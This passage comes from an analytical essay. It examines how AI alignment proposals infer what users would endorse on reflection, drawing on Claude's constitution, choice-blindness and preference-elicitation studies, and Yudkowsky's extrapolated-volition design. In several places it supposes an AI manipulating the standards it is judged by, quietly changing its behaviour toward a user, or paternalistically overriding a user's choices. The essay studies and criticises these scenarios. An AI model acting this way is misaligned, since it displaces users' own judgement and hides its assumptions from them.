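Stricter rules could stop an AI from influencing the standards it will be judged by. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a rule from Carroll and colleagues that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to have. Both apps would probably fail this test, but the paper points out that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. A designer could instead describe the likely change to Ruth beforehand and ask whether she would welcome it. She might be happy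 to become someone who prefers sleep, but not to be shamed into it.

Even without manipulation, the system has to infer $\theta_T$ from Ruth's behaviour, feedback and language, and an AI that plans ahead must predict it before she reaches it. So although the formula makes Ruth the judge, in practice the AI would often decide based on its own estimate of her.

### Leaving the judgement to the model

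Claude's constitution openly calls for the model to make this kind of estimate. Anthropic describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* (version online in May 2026) that Claude shouldn't encourage people to use or depend on it too much when that doesn't serve their genuine interests, but that dependence a person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable.

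Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in her interest. Claude usually can't wait a week while she thinks it over, so it has to extrapolate what she would endorse, often from a single conversation.

This passage combines two standards: what would be in a person's genuine interest, which is close to ideal endorsement, and what she would endorse on reflection, which is a fact about her. The two agree for most requests, but they can conflict. Suppose a widower talks to Claude every evening. His daughter has suggested a bereavement group, and after thinking about it for a month he has decided that he prefers the conversations. He endorses his reliance on Claude, though it may not be good for him. A model that assumed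 people deep down want what is good for them would infer that he really wanted to join the group, and so would miss the conflict.

Askell and Carlsmith include several protections against this. They tell Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also recommend that Claude provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support, which would suit the widower reasonably well.

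The instruction to ask helps least where the bias is strongest, because a model that is confident about what the user would endorse won't find any ambiguity to ask about. Askell and Carlsmith also suggest that Claude draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life, so that it doesn't impose its own idea of what is good. This may protect users from a model's eccentric opinions, but it offers less protection from a mistake that most people make, since human writing presumably also contains the good-true-self belief.

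Users can correct Claude only if they know what it has assumed. If it tells the widower that it is mentioning the group because it thinks he would want more company, he can say that he wouldn't. He has no chance to object if it makes its replies shorter each evening without telling him. The stakes also vary a good deal. A wrong guess about whether someone wants to learn Python, for example, wastes a few minutes.

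A developer could attempt something similar with one line in a prompt, telling a model to do what the user would have wanted if she had thought it over. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a related shortcut, having a model judge its own answers by a vague word such as "good" or "wise". They think this could work, but that nobody could inspect the values the model was applying or make sure they were better than average.

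Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about constitutions in general, including OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. They argue that plain text doesn't settle what a principle like "be helpful" requires in a new case. The same is true of "endorse on reflection". Claude's constitution at least surrounds the phrase with examples and warnings, while a one-line prompt gives the model no such guidance. Developers could run the mirror-case test on a model with each kind of instruction to see whether the warnings make a difference.

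### How exposed is each method?

The exposure ratings in this table are estimates based on how each method works, because the published trials didn't measure the effect of the good-true-self belief.

| Method | Who judges | Exposure to the belief | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph: interviews | The participant, with GPT-4 wording her values | Fairly low | Let her edit the card, and tell her accurately how developers will use it |
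| Moral graph: votes on wisdom | Other participants, reading about a fictional person | High | Reverse the stories, and ask people who hold the old value |
| Full-stack alignment: personal assistants | The user, within limits set by a model of what counts as a value | Moderate | Ask the user before treating a want as an addiction |
| Reflective verbal reward design | The user, with a language model suggesting criteria and judging new cases | Fairly low | Vary the suggestions, and compare the model's mistakes with its own opinions |
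| Constructive alignment | The user's later self, as the AI estimates it | Moderate, but high if designers exempt changes they approve of | Limit influence equally in both directions, and ask the user beforehand |
| Claude's constitution | Claude | High when the user hasn't given a considered view, lower when Claude asks | Run mirror cases, and have Claude state its assumptions |
| One-line prompt to do what the user would have wanted | The model | High | Run mirror cases, and ask the user where possible |

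## How reliable are people's reports of what they themselves endorse?

The simplest protection against other people's assumptions about Ruth is to ask her. If she says on Sunday that she wants to keep her hour of videos, an app can take her word for it without anyone having to judge who she is deep down. Asking her would have prevented her sister's mistake. But the good-true-self belief could still affect her answer, because she may hold it about herself.

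Suppose she tells the app that she wants to stop watching at night. Her answer could be wrong because she doesn't know her own values. She may see the videos as an empty habit without noticing how much she values an hour when nobody needs her. She could also be presenting herself favourably, if she has already decided to keep the hour but thinks admitting it would sound lazy. Or she may have had no view until the app asked, and formed one while answering. Reflection is supposed to form views, but it's a problem when the view depends on an accident, such as the wording of the question, and the app treats it as something she has long believed.

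### Flattering answers

In the first study of *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, participants were more reluctant to call a bad act a true preference when it was their own than when it was a stranger's. According to the averages in *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*, they rated their own preference and a stranger's almost the same for harmless acts (4.03 and 3.94 on a seven-point scale). For bad acts, such as stealing a sandwich, they gave both lower ratings, especially themselves (2.31, compared with 2.95 for the stranger).

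They may have known that they don't steal, but the result still suggests that people moralise about themselves as well as others. If Ruth is ashamed of scrolling, she might give the same answer as a disapproving rater.

In *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values*, Kim, Christy and colleagues (2018) tested whether people give more moral answers when they focus on being authentic. Participants said how much money they would need to do each of 20 acts that break moral norms, such as kicking a dog hard in the head. They answered on a scale from 1 (would do it for nothing) to 8 (would never do it for any amount), and they answered every item at least twice, under different instructions.

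| Whose behaviour | Focused on being authentic | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One's own (192 students) | 6.17 | 5.91 thinking rationally |
| One's own (156 students) | 6.54 | 6.33 thinking rationally, 6.46 trusting one's gut |
| One's own (213 adults online) | 5.93 | 5.76 answering realistically |
| A typical person's (244 students) | 6.13 | 5.70 thinking rationally, 5.45 in ordinary circumstances |

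Participants generally thought they would need more money to do wrong if they were being authentic. The differences in the first three rows are small, and the one between authenticity and gut feeling could easily be due to chance. However, focusing on authenticity hardly changed the price people put on breaking norms about respecting authority. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may see defying authority as authentic in itself.

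The last row shows the results of a check on whether participants were just trying to look good. They had little reason to flatter a "typical person", yet the effect was larger, which suggests that they sincerely think people's authentic selves are moral. The students' ratings of a typical person being authentic (6.13) were close to the first group's ratings of themselves being authentic (6.17), and the gap was larger mostly because the students gave a typical person a low rating in ordinary circumstances. Perhaps people think that everyone's true self is about equally decent, but that other people act on theirs less often. The two groups answered different questionnaires, so this comparison is only suggestive.

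A more serious problem is that Kim and colleagues found no effect in two further studies that gave each participant only one instruction. Someone who sees "authentic" and "rational" side by side may guess that the answers are supposed to differ. Kim and colleagues reply that the side-by-side design could exaggerate the effect but not reverse it, and they did find an effect overall when they combined all eight of their studies. But an app would normally ask Ruth its question once, as the two studies that found no effect did. So a developer who asks "What do you truly want?" instead of "What do you want?" probably shouldn't expect very different answers. The prices were also hypothetical, so the experiments can't show whether thinking about authenticity makes people behave any better.

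### Defending a view one never stated

The most dramatic evidence against self-reports comes from experiments on choice blindness. When a researcher secretly swaps people's choice for one they rejected, they fail to object and often explain why they chose it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a clipboard, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The statements were abstract principles for some people and issues then in the Swedish news for others.

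The first page carried a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a new set of statements, some of which reversed the originals. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state ought to forbid mass surveillance of email now found the same rating beside a statement that the state ought to permit it. The researchers then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which were to reversed statements.

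Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals of their answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had at least once argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer. Weak opinions can't explain all of this, because nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings also went uncorrected. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

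These people may still have had real opinions. The rating was in their own handwriting, and the researcher had just repeated it back to them as their view. Many who objected assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Someone less sure of her memory might reasonably have trusted the written rating. Hall and colleagues also point out that on a question as complicated as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, being willing to argue either side may show flexibility.

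In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with a task that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one and explained why. Four times for each person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

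Wu takes this as evidence that people construct their preferences while a developer is asking for them. That may be true, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it. The participants had no prior attachment to either answer and could easily have forgotten which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they preferred. More importantly, a developer would normally store the choice made before the swap, which the swap doesn't change. Having people judge the same pair again a week later would better test whether that first choice reflected a real preference.

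The result matters more when a system describes a person's values and asks them to confirm it, as the chatbot did in the moral graph trial. If people can defend the reverse of their own opinion, their approval of a neatly worded summary is weak evidence that the summary is right. A developer could test this by occasionally showing users a wrong summary, with their prior consent, and counting how many object.

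### Did they really fail to notice?

Some people who don't seem to notice that their choice has been swapped may just be too polite or too puzzled to mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and swapped their choice on eight of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't objected to, and they seldom picked a trial without a swap. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't report.

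Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One reacted with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing it. So a fluent explanation doesn't show that the speaker believes it.

The evidence was weaker when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white photographs of faces, like those in the classic experiments. The 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. They may have noticed others and forgotten them, since they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported. Neither experiment tested moral opinions. Hall and colleagues did ask their participants afterwards, in increasingly pointed questions, whether they had suspected anything, and few more people said yes. But the researchers asked only those who voiced a suspicion to point out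 the altered statements, so anyone who noticed a reversal and kept quiet would still have counted as fooled.

Trust in the researcher also seems to matter. In three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that participants were more likely to report a mismatch if the experimenter seemed unreliable. Users who trust a polished app might therefore be less likely to correct it.

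As Wu notes, a developer who collects only people's answers gets the same false record whether those people missed the mistake or kept quiet about it. But the remedy depends on which happened. If Ruth noticed the mistake, a prominent button saying "that's not what I meant" may be enough, but if she didn't, she needs to see her original words.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people may come to like an option more after being falsely told that they chose it. If an app falsely told Ruth that she had decided to quit, she might start to agree. Her next report could then be accurate about a preference that the app had created.

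### Knowing what moved one's choices

However, people can be surprisingly good at describing their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Other participants chose between films. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

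The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices themselves. In the standard model, the value of a home to someone is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the home's score on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is how much that attribute matters to her. Only 40% of participants seemed to choose this way, so Morris and colleagues also fitted simpler rules, such as going by one attribute and ignoring the rest.

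The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations among the other participants were still 0.75 and 0.82.

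A separate group of observers did worse than the participants themselves, even though each observer saw all 100 of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, which the participants did not. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers who were demographically similar to the participant did no better than the rest. This is good evidence for asking the person, since a paid rater usually knows far less about a user than these observers knew about the participants.

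But this was a favourable test of self-knowledge. The researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and asked them straight afterwards. Participants also had little reason to flatter themselves, since few people are ashamed of caring about kitchens. Most importantly, Morris and colleagues measured whether people knew what had influenced their choices, not whether they endorsed it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could describe the drug's pull perfectly. Ruth might know exactly why she picks one clip over another and still be unsure whether she wants to spend her nights that way.

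People's accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including how much insight people thought they had, reliably predicted accuracy, so developers can't identify reliable reporters by asking people how self-aware they are.

### Telling a machine what one wants

People can know what they prefer and still describe it badly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of instructing an AI agent to choose between lotteries. Their 267 participants made 13 choices and then wrote instructions describing their preferences. One agent received only a participant's choices, and another received only the instructions. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and predicted the participant's choices in 13 new problems. Participants had reason to write carefully because an agent's choices could determine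 their bonus.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the participant's choices | 73% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% matters because an agent that knew nothing about the participant already scored 65%. From that baseline, the choices improved predictions by nine points and the instructions by six. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the instructions.

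Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference to the difficulty of articulating preferences. Language itself was precise enough, since Claude's descriptions of the same choices worked almost as well as the choices themselves, though Claude needed about six times as many characters. But instructions written by GPT-5.4 were no better than people's own, so having a model write them isn't guaranteed to help.

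The average also hides large differences between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices helped most with people whose preferences don't fit the standard economic theory of risk, perhaps because such preferences are easier to show than to explain. For example, someone might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the theory, her preference shouldn't change when both probabilities are divided by four.

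Participants were not clearly better than chance at choosing the method that suited them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% chose that agent to act for them. So letting users decide whether an AI should follow their words or their past behaviour won't necessarily give them what they want. The choice of model also matters. When the written instructions and past behaviour pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

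These results don't show whether Ruth's app should trust her choices. Ellis and Huang scored each agent by how well it predicted further choices, which is reasonable for lotteries. By the same standard, an agent that learned from Ruth's nights would get a perfect score for playing the next clip. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that temptation or a wish to look good can make it unclear which preferences are a person's true ones, but their participants had little reason to feel either.

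### Ranking posts by what people say they want

Social media offers a better test, because people often can't resist posts that they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed and the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown. The algorithm chose posts largely by predicting what the user would engage with. Users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

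The algorithm's posts were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. In an earlier preprint of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the differences as 0.47 standard deviations for anger and 0.24 each for partisanship and hostility. Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading these posts. They didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked, so engagement was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

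Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the posts that each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. GPT-4's labels for the posts gave broadly the same results, which suggests that users weren't simply calling any post they disliked "angry". However, the feed may also have reinforced users' existing opinions by favouring posts that agreed with them.

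This new bias is evidence against the view that people's stated wishes are better than their clicks in every respect. The self-reports may still be accurate, though. Many people may sincerely want to hear mostly from their own side, and may still want it after thinking it over. A designer who filtered out that wish because it seemed unworthy of users would be replacing what they endorse with what the designer thinks it would be good for them to endorse.

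Users gave these answers one post at a time, so the answers were stated preferences and not necessarily reflective endorsements. No one used the new feed for a month and then reported whether they were glad of it.

More recent evidence suggests that people's statements about their values are more than self-flattery. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 Americans said they valued with the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). The more someone said they cared about a value, the more it tended to appear in posts from accounts they had chosen to follow (an average rank correlation of 0.30). Stated values correlated negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

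The posts people liked and reposted matched their stated values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. An algorithm that counts an angry reply as a sign of interest will misjudge what the user values. However, the results for likes, reposts and replies come from only 149 users. Reposting is also public, so people may be presenting themselves favourably there as well as in the survey. Private behaviour would be a stronger check on what people say they value.

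### Where the good-true-self belief comes in

If Ruth's belief that her true self is good distorts her answers, it should push them towards what she considers good. That could explain why she misses some of her own values. If she thinks idle hours are wasteful, she might sincerely conclude that she doesn't "really" want hers, even though she cares about them. The belief wouldn't explain why people struggle to describe how they choose between lotteries, since neither option is more virtuous.

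The belief isn't needed to explain why people present themselves favourably, either. Ruth can tell the app that she wants to quit while knowing that she doesn't, perhaps to impress someone. The usual remedy is to promise her that nobody will read her answer, which should make it more honest. But the belief could make her give the same answer sincerely, and then the promise wouldn't help, because she would be mistaken about herself in private too.

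Choice blindness needs another explanation. Hall and colleagues' participants defended whichever position the survey form attributed to them, for or against surveillance, so a belief in their own goodness can't have determined which side they defended. That belief could still influence how people form views in ordinary life. Ruth might settle an open question by asking what the real Ruth would want, and assume that the real Ruth goes to bed on time. If she still stands by that answer months later, she now endorses it, however she arrived at it.

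A developer could test for the belief by comparing users who say they want to give up something they disapprove of, such as watching late-night videos, with users who say they want to give up something they admire, such as volunteering that exhausts them. After a month, the developer would ask both groups whether they still endorse the decision. If the belief distorts self-reports, more people in the first group than in the second should have discovered that they valued what they gave up. The developer has to ask about endorsement rather than relapse, because someone who goes back to the videos may still wish she hadn't.

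## Is it a mistake to expect people's considered values to be good?

Suppose Ruth keeps her hour of videos for a year. She reads about the effects of short nights, asks her doctor, tries going to bed early for a month, and still decides the hour is worth it. Her sister hears all this and says again that, on reflection, Ruth would want to give it up.

If that is a prediction, it has been a poor one. But the sister may mean that Ruth would give up the hour if she thought really well and looked after herself as she should. Nothing Ruth says can refute this, because her sister can always reply that Ruth hasn't reflected well enough yet.

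"What she would endorse on reflection" therefore has two readings. On the predictive reading, it means the answer Ruth would actually give under conditions that could be specified in advance, such as a month's thought with the facts about sleep in front of her. On the ideal reading, it means what she would approve of at her best, which depends on a judgement about what is good. An observer using the ideal reading is therefore not wrong to rely on some idea of the good, but she is wrong if she then reports the result as a prediction of Ruth's answer. Ruth can still ask why her sister's idea of the good should be the one that counts.

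Small changes in wording can move a developer from one reading to the other. She can ask raters what a user would say after a month's thought, then check their answers by interviewing the user later. But if she asks what the user would want at their best, the raters will give opinions about how the user should live, and interviews can't settle their disagreements.

Yudkowsky's proposal treats extrapolated values both as a prediction and as an ideal. He wanted to define the machine's task so that approximating the answer would be "a question of simple fact". Even his clause about the people we wished we were concerns a fact, namely which changes Fred would make to himself. But when he described his own moral uncertainty, he treated the prediction as an ideal, saying that all he could do was take the reply he would give under such conditions and "call it the right answer". He didn't give humankind's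 extrapolated wishes the same standing. He wrote that they would have no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match them.

### Does the belief lead to false predictions?

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas and colleagues call the tendency the "good true self bias", which suggests that it is an error. The best argument that it is an error starts from Strohminger and colleagues' view that no true self exists. If they are right, someone who predicts Ruth's decisions from her good true self is relying on something that doesn't exist. Two observers with the same evidence but different morals will make different predictions, so at least one will be wrong. Neither will learn from a failed prediction if they can always say that Ruth's true self hasn't come out yet.

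That is a serious objection to the reasoning, but bad reasoning can still produce accurate predictions. Sailors found their way for centuries by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turned around the Earth. If most people's considered answers are decent, observers who expect decency will usually be right, whether or not anyone has a true self. Strohminger and colleagues allow for this when they say the belief may be "a useful fiction".

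In related research, both American and Japanese participants expected bad traits, such as unkindness or poor eyesight, to correct themselves over time. Many unkind children do grow kinder, but poor eyesight seldom corrects itself, so at least some of this optimism goes beyond the evidence.

### The case for charity

The most ambitious defence is that the true self exists. Cognition and Culture's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, a reply to the review by Strohminger and colleagues, suggests that the phrase may refer to whichever of a person's desires aim at a meaningful life. The true self could then be real even if people were wrong about much else to do with it, just as lightning is real even though the Vikings wrongly thought that Thor threw it.

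The reply proposes looking for these desires in what dying people regret. It cites Bronnie Ware, an Australian nurse who cared for people in the last twelve weeks of their lives. According to Ware, they commonly regretted working too much and chasing money, and wished they had spent more time with friends and family.

This is weak evidence. It comes from one nurse's account, and dying people may say what they think a kind listener would like to hear. They may also not be the best judges of how they should have lived at forty, when they still had rent to pay.

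The reply has a better argument that doesn't depend on deathbeds. If an observer knows that someone has a moral compass but not where it points, the most rational bet may be that it points the same way as the observer's own. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that an observer has no idea what share of people hold a certain value, and so treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If $k$ of the $n$ people she knows about hold it, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next person does too:

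$$P = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If she knows only her own view, and she holds the value, then $k = n = 1$ and the probability is two thirds, so it is reasonable for her to assume that a stranger agrees with her. If she then asks ten other people and only three hold the value, then $k = 4$ and $n = 11$, and the probability falls to 5/13, or about 38%. Assuming that she is a typical member of the group, her own opinion counts as one person's, and other people's answers should soon outweigh it.

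Cognition and Culture's reply goes further than this calculation allows. It argues that the same bet may be rational even about a man who loudly proclaims that beating his wife is good, since people often act against their own moral compass. That may be true of some such men. But as a general rule, it would make people's testimony worthless whenever the observer disapproved of it. Ruth has spent a year on her question and has answered it, so her sister no longer needs the kind of bet one makes about strangers.

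Assuming that people's considered values are good can also have practical benefits. A teacher who assumes that a rude pupil would like to behave better may treat him more patiently, and the pupil may behave better in response. An AI could do some good by making the same assumption about its users. These benefits can be a sound reason to be kind to people even if the assumption about what they endorse is often false.

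### Who chooses the ideal?

Philosophers have worked out the ideal reading in most detail as a theory of what is good for a person. Norlin (1995) summarises it as the view that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped her situation and the ways her life might go, in her imagination as well as her intellect. This informed version of her is her "Ideal Advisor". Connie Rosati argued against the theory in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin was reviewing. One of Rosati's premises is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about.

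In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu reports Rosati's objection that full-information theories can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives. Suppose Ruth feels she must always be useful to someone, but would like to become a person who can sit still. If a theorist takes her current motives and adds all the facts, the resulting advisor may be a very well-informed woman who still can't sit still. Ruth might reasonably ask why she should listen to this advisor. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are among a person's current motives.

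That seems right, since Ruth already has the wish to sit still. But her advisor now has an ideal and a compulsion that conflict, and she won't necessarily learn from more facts how much weight to give each. The theorist has to decide, or find a way for Ruth to decide.

David Sobel raised another problem in 1994. A person's outlook changes over her life, so she has many possible advisors, and they may disagree. Even with the same information, Ruth at thirty-five might defend her hour and Ruth at sixty might call it a waste. A theorist could follow the older Ruth because she has seen more, or the younger one because she is the person who has to get up at six.

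Even with "full information", the way a person learns the facts can affect what she concludes. Ruth could learn the facts about sleep from a table, from a film about a mother who fell asleep at the wheel, or by spending a month without her hour, and she might reach a different conclusion each time. Watson thought that a person's values show in a cool moment, and relying on such moments is sensible for most decisions. But someone who wants to know how much his brother mattered to him may learn more at the funeral than in a calm hour afterwards.

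Philosophers have considered three ways to choose the conditions for reflection, and each has a problem. Facts about the world aren't enough by themselves, because they don't determine how they should be weighed. Ruth could choose the conditions, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the videos, and her current view of good reflection might be mistaken. Appealing to what she would choose if she had reflected well is circular. It also isn't enough that Ruth approves of a process once it ends, because successful indoctrination produces the same approval.

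The strongest argument that observers can't avoid reading the good into other people's considered values is that anyone who sets the conditions for reflection makes a value judgement. But they don't have to choose the answer too. A developer who decides that Ruth should have a month to think, accurate information about sleep and nobody pressing her has made several such judgements, yet her answer can still surprise him. If he keeps changing the conditions until she goes to bed, he has chosen the answer himself. He can guard against this by fixing the conditions before he knows what answer they produce, as researchers fix their methods when they preregister a study.

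He can also leave the conditions for reflection somewhat vague. If Ruth would keep her hour whether she thought about it for a week or a year, and whether or not her sister was in the room, it doesn't matter much which conditions he picks. If her answer would change with the conditions, there may be no fact about what she would endorse on reflection, and he should tell her so and let her choose. Her choice would then partly determine her values as well as reveal them.

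### Expecting others to come round

People's forecasts of public opinion give some idea of how well they predict other people's later views. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers et al. (2017) asked 254 Americans for their views on nine subjects and how they expected public opinion to change. On every subject, most participants expected it to move towards their own view, from 64% for being a fan of professional basketball to 91% for support for Donald Trump. The share was 72% for Apple versus Android phones, which suggests that people can expect others to come to agree with them even when they have no moral stake in the question.

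Some of this could be accurate forecasting. If opinion is moving in one direction and most participants already lean that way, most will correctly predict that others will come to agree with them. Comparing opposite camps is more informative. Among participants who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91% thought that more Americans would want this in twenty years. Among those who wanted it to be harder, 47% thought so. The second group was nearly evenly split, so not everyone is sure that opinion will move their way. A country's opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind, because many people will die or come of age in twenty years.

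In the second study, which used a shorter period, 602 online workers estimated what share of the workers taking the survey supported Trump and what the share would be a year later.

| Participants | Estimated support now | Estimated support in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 49% | 57% |
| Trump opponents | 37% | 29% |

Trump's supporters and opponents disagreed by 12 points about his current support and by 28 points about his future support. Since support can't both rise and fall, at least one group was wrong about the direction. The pattern held when money was at stake. Participants could earn a bonus that depended on how support for Trump changed, plus an extra dollar for accurately estimating the size of that bonus. They tended to predict whichever change would pay them more, but supporters expected more support than opponents did whether the bonus rewarded a rise or a fall.

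Rogers et al. explain the result by "naive realism". People think they see the world as it is, so they assume that those who disagree are uninformed, irrational or biased, and will have a chance to discover the truth in time. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was strongest for views that people regarded as matters of fact rather than taste. It also appeared outside the United States, in a study covering China, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Paralysis through optimism*, Todd Rogers says that partisans often seem to expect that others "will eventually come to see the obviousness of their correctness".

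These participants were predicting what groups would think, not what one person would conclude after reflection. But extrapolation seems likely to encourage the same mistake, because observers have to imagine someone who knows more, and they usually think more knowledge would favour their side. A rater could make this mistake about Ruth without believing she is good deep down. He only has to think that the facts about sleep settle the matter and that she hasn't taken them in. Developers who want to measure the good-true-self belief would therefore need some questions without moral content, to see how much of the error remains when goodness isn't involved.

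Harvard Kennedy School also reports that Rogers thinks people may do less to bring about a favourable future if they expect it to happen anyway. Similarly, a developer who is sure that users will come to agree with her may see little need to ask them what they think.

### Would people's considered wishes agree?

A proposal like Yudkowsky's works only if people's extrapolated wishes agree on a good deal, and what they agree on is worth having. He imagined a critic who thinks that other people are "no-good rotten bastards", and replied that the critic must be comparing them with something nicer, which a human mind imagined. Extrapolation would draw on people's capacity to recoil from bad outcomes.

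Yudkowsky gave two more reasons for hope. The first was that the wish to be a better person looked culturally universal to him, though he admitted this was an impression and called it "worthless reasoning". The second was that people's moral ideas have improved over the last few thousand years. He noted that many Americans could remember when black passengers had to sit at the back of the bus, and he wanted the extrapolation to go far enough to reveal which of our own practices will seem as bad.

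The reply to the critic shows only that the critic has a standard by which other people fail. It doesn't show that those people share the standard, or that it would outweigh their other values if they did. History is better evidence that people's considered values tend to be good. Still, we measure moral progress by our current values, and almost any society that judged its past by its own values would find that it had improved.

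Yudkowsky imagined the Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had gone, but most of them would be disgusted by interracial marriage. He thought something about the future was guaranteed to horrify us too, however well things went. If he is right, then even if we are justified in expecting people's considered values to be good, that doesn't justify assuming they match our own. Someone in 1800 might have correctly believed that people were good deep down and still have predicted that, on reflection, they would forbid interracial marriage.

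Yudkowsky also proposed that the AI should do less the more unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are ("spread"), the more they contradict one another ("muddle"), and the harder they would be to explain to the person as he is now ("distance"). A person who would refuse a banana if given one, but complain if not, has muddled wishes. As spread, muddle and distance increase, the AI should cut back on promoting things sooner than on preventing them.

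His example is a world in which our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. This may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. It probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI shouldn't guess. It should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. (Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs didn't belong in the starting design, because they might make early mistakes too hard to correct.)

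A rule of doing less when unsure would protect Ruth from an app that locks her out at eleven on a guess. The preference for preventing over promoting would protect her less, because a designer can describe almost any interference as prevention, and could say that locking her out prevents a short night.

In a harder case, people do agree, but on something terrible. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since none of the voters would be among the victims. He called this "a real possibility".

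He nevertheless refused to exclude it by building in a preference for compassion over hatred. He wanted the extrapolation to take into account his own judgement that compassion is better, along with everyone else's judgements. He also thought that anyone who tampered with the procedure to make it come out "right" might as well abandon it. The programmers could have the power to stop the process but not to steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it. If the judge rejected it, they could start again with a different design, such as extrapolating from an idealised human with a push towards altruism, but he thought they should be very reluctant to make more than about three attempts.

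If the programmers have three attempts, choosing one of the three results conveys $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information, which Yudkowsky treated as their influence over the future. The same measure applies to ordinary AI development. Suppose a developer writes 32 versions of an instruction to raters, looks at the labels each produces, and keeps the version whose labels seem most sensible to her. She may have put up to five bits of her own opinion into the data, even if no individual rater shares it.

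A Last Judge, who could only approve or veto the extrapolated outcome, would have little room to impose his values, but he could make a very large mistake by vetoing a good outcome. A judge from 1800 might well have vetoed the world of 2000.

### Values that reflection might not improve

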